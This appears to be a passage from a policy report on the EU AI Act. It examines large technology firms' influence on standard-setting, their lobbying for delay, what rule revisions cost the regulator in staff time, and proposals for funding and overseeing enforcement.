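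The dispute over quality management comes closest to a case of raising rivals' costs. American companies pressed the committee to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Companies that already followed it would have had little to change. The Commission rejected it because it covers risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The dispute delayed work on the European standard by more than a year. The quality system is the largest item in a small supplier's forecast costs.

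Some participants suspected that the large companies wanted the delay, though nobody has shown this. Because the standards were late, legislators postponed the high-risk duties, which also gave small suppliers more time.

Small Business Standards, an EU-funded body that represents small firms, has no vote in the committee but leads the working group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU gives it about €1.65 million a year for its work on standards in every industry. Together with the bodies for consumers, the environment and trade unions, which also have no vote, it receives about €4.2 million a year. The five technology companies' lobbying budget is about eight times that total, but it covers many EU laws and may not include any spending on standards.

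### Lobbying for delay and deregulation

Outside these committees too, large developers have mostly lobbied for fewer rules and later enforcement. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that technology businesses and companies that use their products pressed the Commission to delay enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI's chief executive told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and that the company was lobbying against California's SB 1047 fifteen months later. That bill would have applied only to the largest developers, so a strategy of burdening small rivals is unlikely to explain OpenAI's opposition.

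Smaller firms have also won changes. The Omnibus widened the EU's relief for smaller companies, and California's revenue test exempts most start-ups from the state's heavier duties. In Washington, by contrast, the leading developers were the ones asking for stable rules in June 2026, and The Next Web reports that the industry was preparing a joint push for them.

There is little evidence that companies use AI rules to raise rivals' costs, but fairly good evidence that large companies have better access to the drafting. That access can favour them even if they have no plan to hurt competitors. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, describes how companies submit their internal policies as a starting point for a draft. The closer the final standard is to a company's existing policy, the less the company has to change. Each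 revision offers the same advantage to whichever company supplies the next draft.

### What a revision costs the regulator

Officials also have to relearn the rules when they change. If each change takes every member of the EU's 36-person unit two weeks of reading, training and adapting to new procedures, five changes in a year would take up 23 per cent of the unit's time, assuming each official works 44 weeks. The share would be the same for a unit twice the size.

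Rewriting guidance and forms takes the same amount of work whatever an authority's size, so it burdens small authorities most, as it does small firms. If this work takes 60 weeks of staff time per rule change, it uses about 4 per cent of the 36-person unit's year and 27 per cent of a five-person authority's. National authorities can save time by copying the AI Office's templates, but then they depend on how quickly the office writes them.

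The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman shows that work on standards and supervision draws on the same staff. Seven officials follow the standards committee, and five of them belong to the AI Office unit that supervises how the AI Act is put into practice. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard and found problems in several areas, so they will have to review the later versions too. Every new standard or amendment takes staff time that could otherwise go to preparing inspections.

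Revising the rules also delays enforcement. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, so inspectors will start gaining experience with them later. When a rule changes during an investigation, the authority has to work with both versions, and its earlier decisions become a less reliable guide for everyone else.

But churn did not cause most of the weakness. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai. The deadline was 2 August 2025, more than three months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Such delays were one reason for the amendment, so here a shortage of capacity helped cause a revision.

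The GDPR's text had not changed by 2020, two years after it began to apply, but 21 of 30 European data protection authorities said that they lacked resources. An AI law could also go unenforced for lack of resources, even if the legislature never amended it.

### Revising rules without leaning on the largest firms

AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to expand its AI Act team from 36 to 160 by 2030. According to the article, officials will probably act mainly on complaints until the team grows. The Commission still faced criticism in October, when Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described complaints about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

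Officials could also write more of the rules themselves. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* proposes a "twin track". Standards bodies would continue to write standards that make products work together, while the Commission would preside over the drafting of those that support digital laws. Its staff currently advise the AI committee but do not draft. With about 35 standards planned, the Commission would need many more technical specialists than the dozen officials who reviewed the drafts, and it would still have to ask companies how their systems work.

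Publishing the names of participants and the minutes of meetings would cost much less. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it did not have them. The Commission also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would shut out the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. The Ombudsman closed the case in November 2026 without finding maladministration, but *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) shows that she still wanted more openness. Disclosure would let a company keep its seat and let outsiders see that seven national experts share an employer.

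*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes moving much of the detailed work of oversight out of government. The state would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy supervision from one of them. The private regulators could update their methods without a new law and pay salaries that attract specialists. However, they would depend on fees from the companies they supervise, and if only three developers remained, losing one client could ruin a regulator. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the clients.

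Expanding the EU's team raises the same question of who pays. The 124 additional posts would cost about €18.6 million a year at €150,000 each, roughly half of what the five technology companies spent on lobbying in 2025. Split among the twelve developers above the compute threshold, this would be about €1.6 million each. If half of them left the market, the other six would pay twice as much, and the regulator would depend on six companies for both its budget and its information. Paying for the posts from the general EU budget would avoid the financial dependence.
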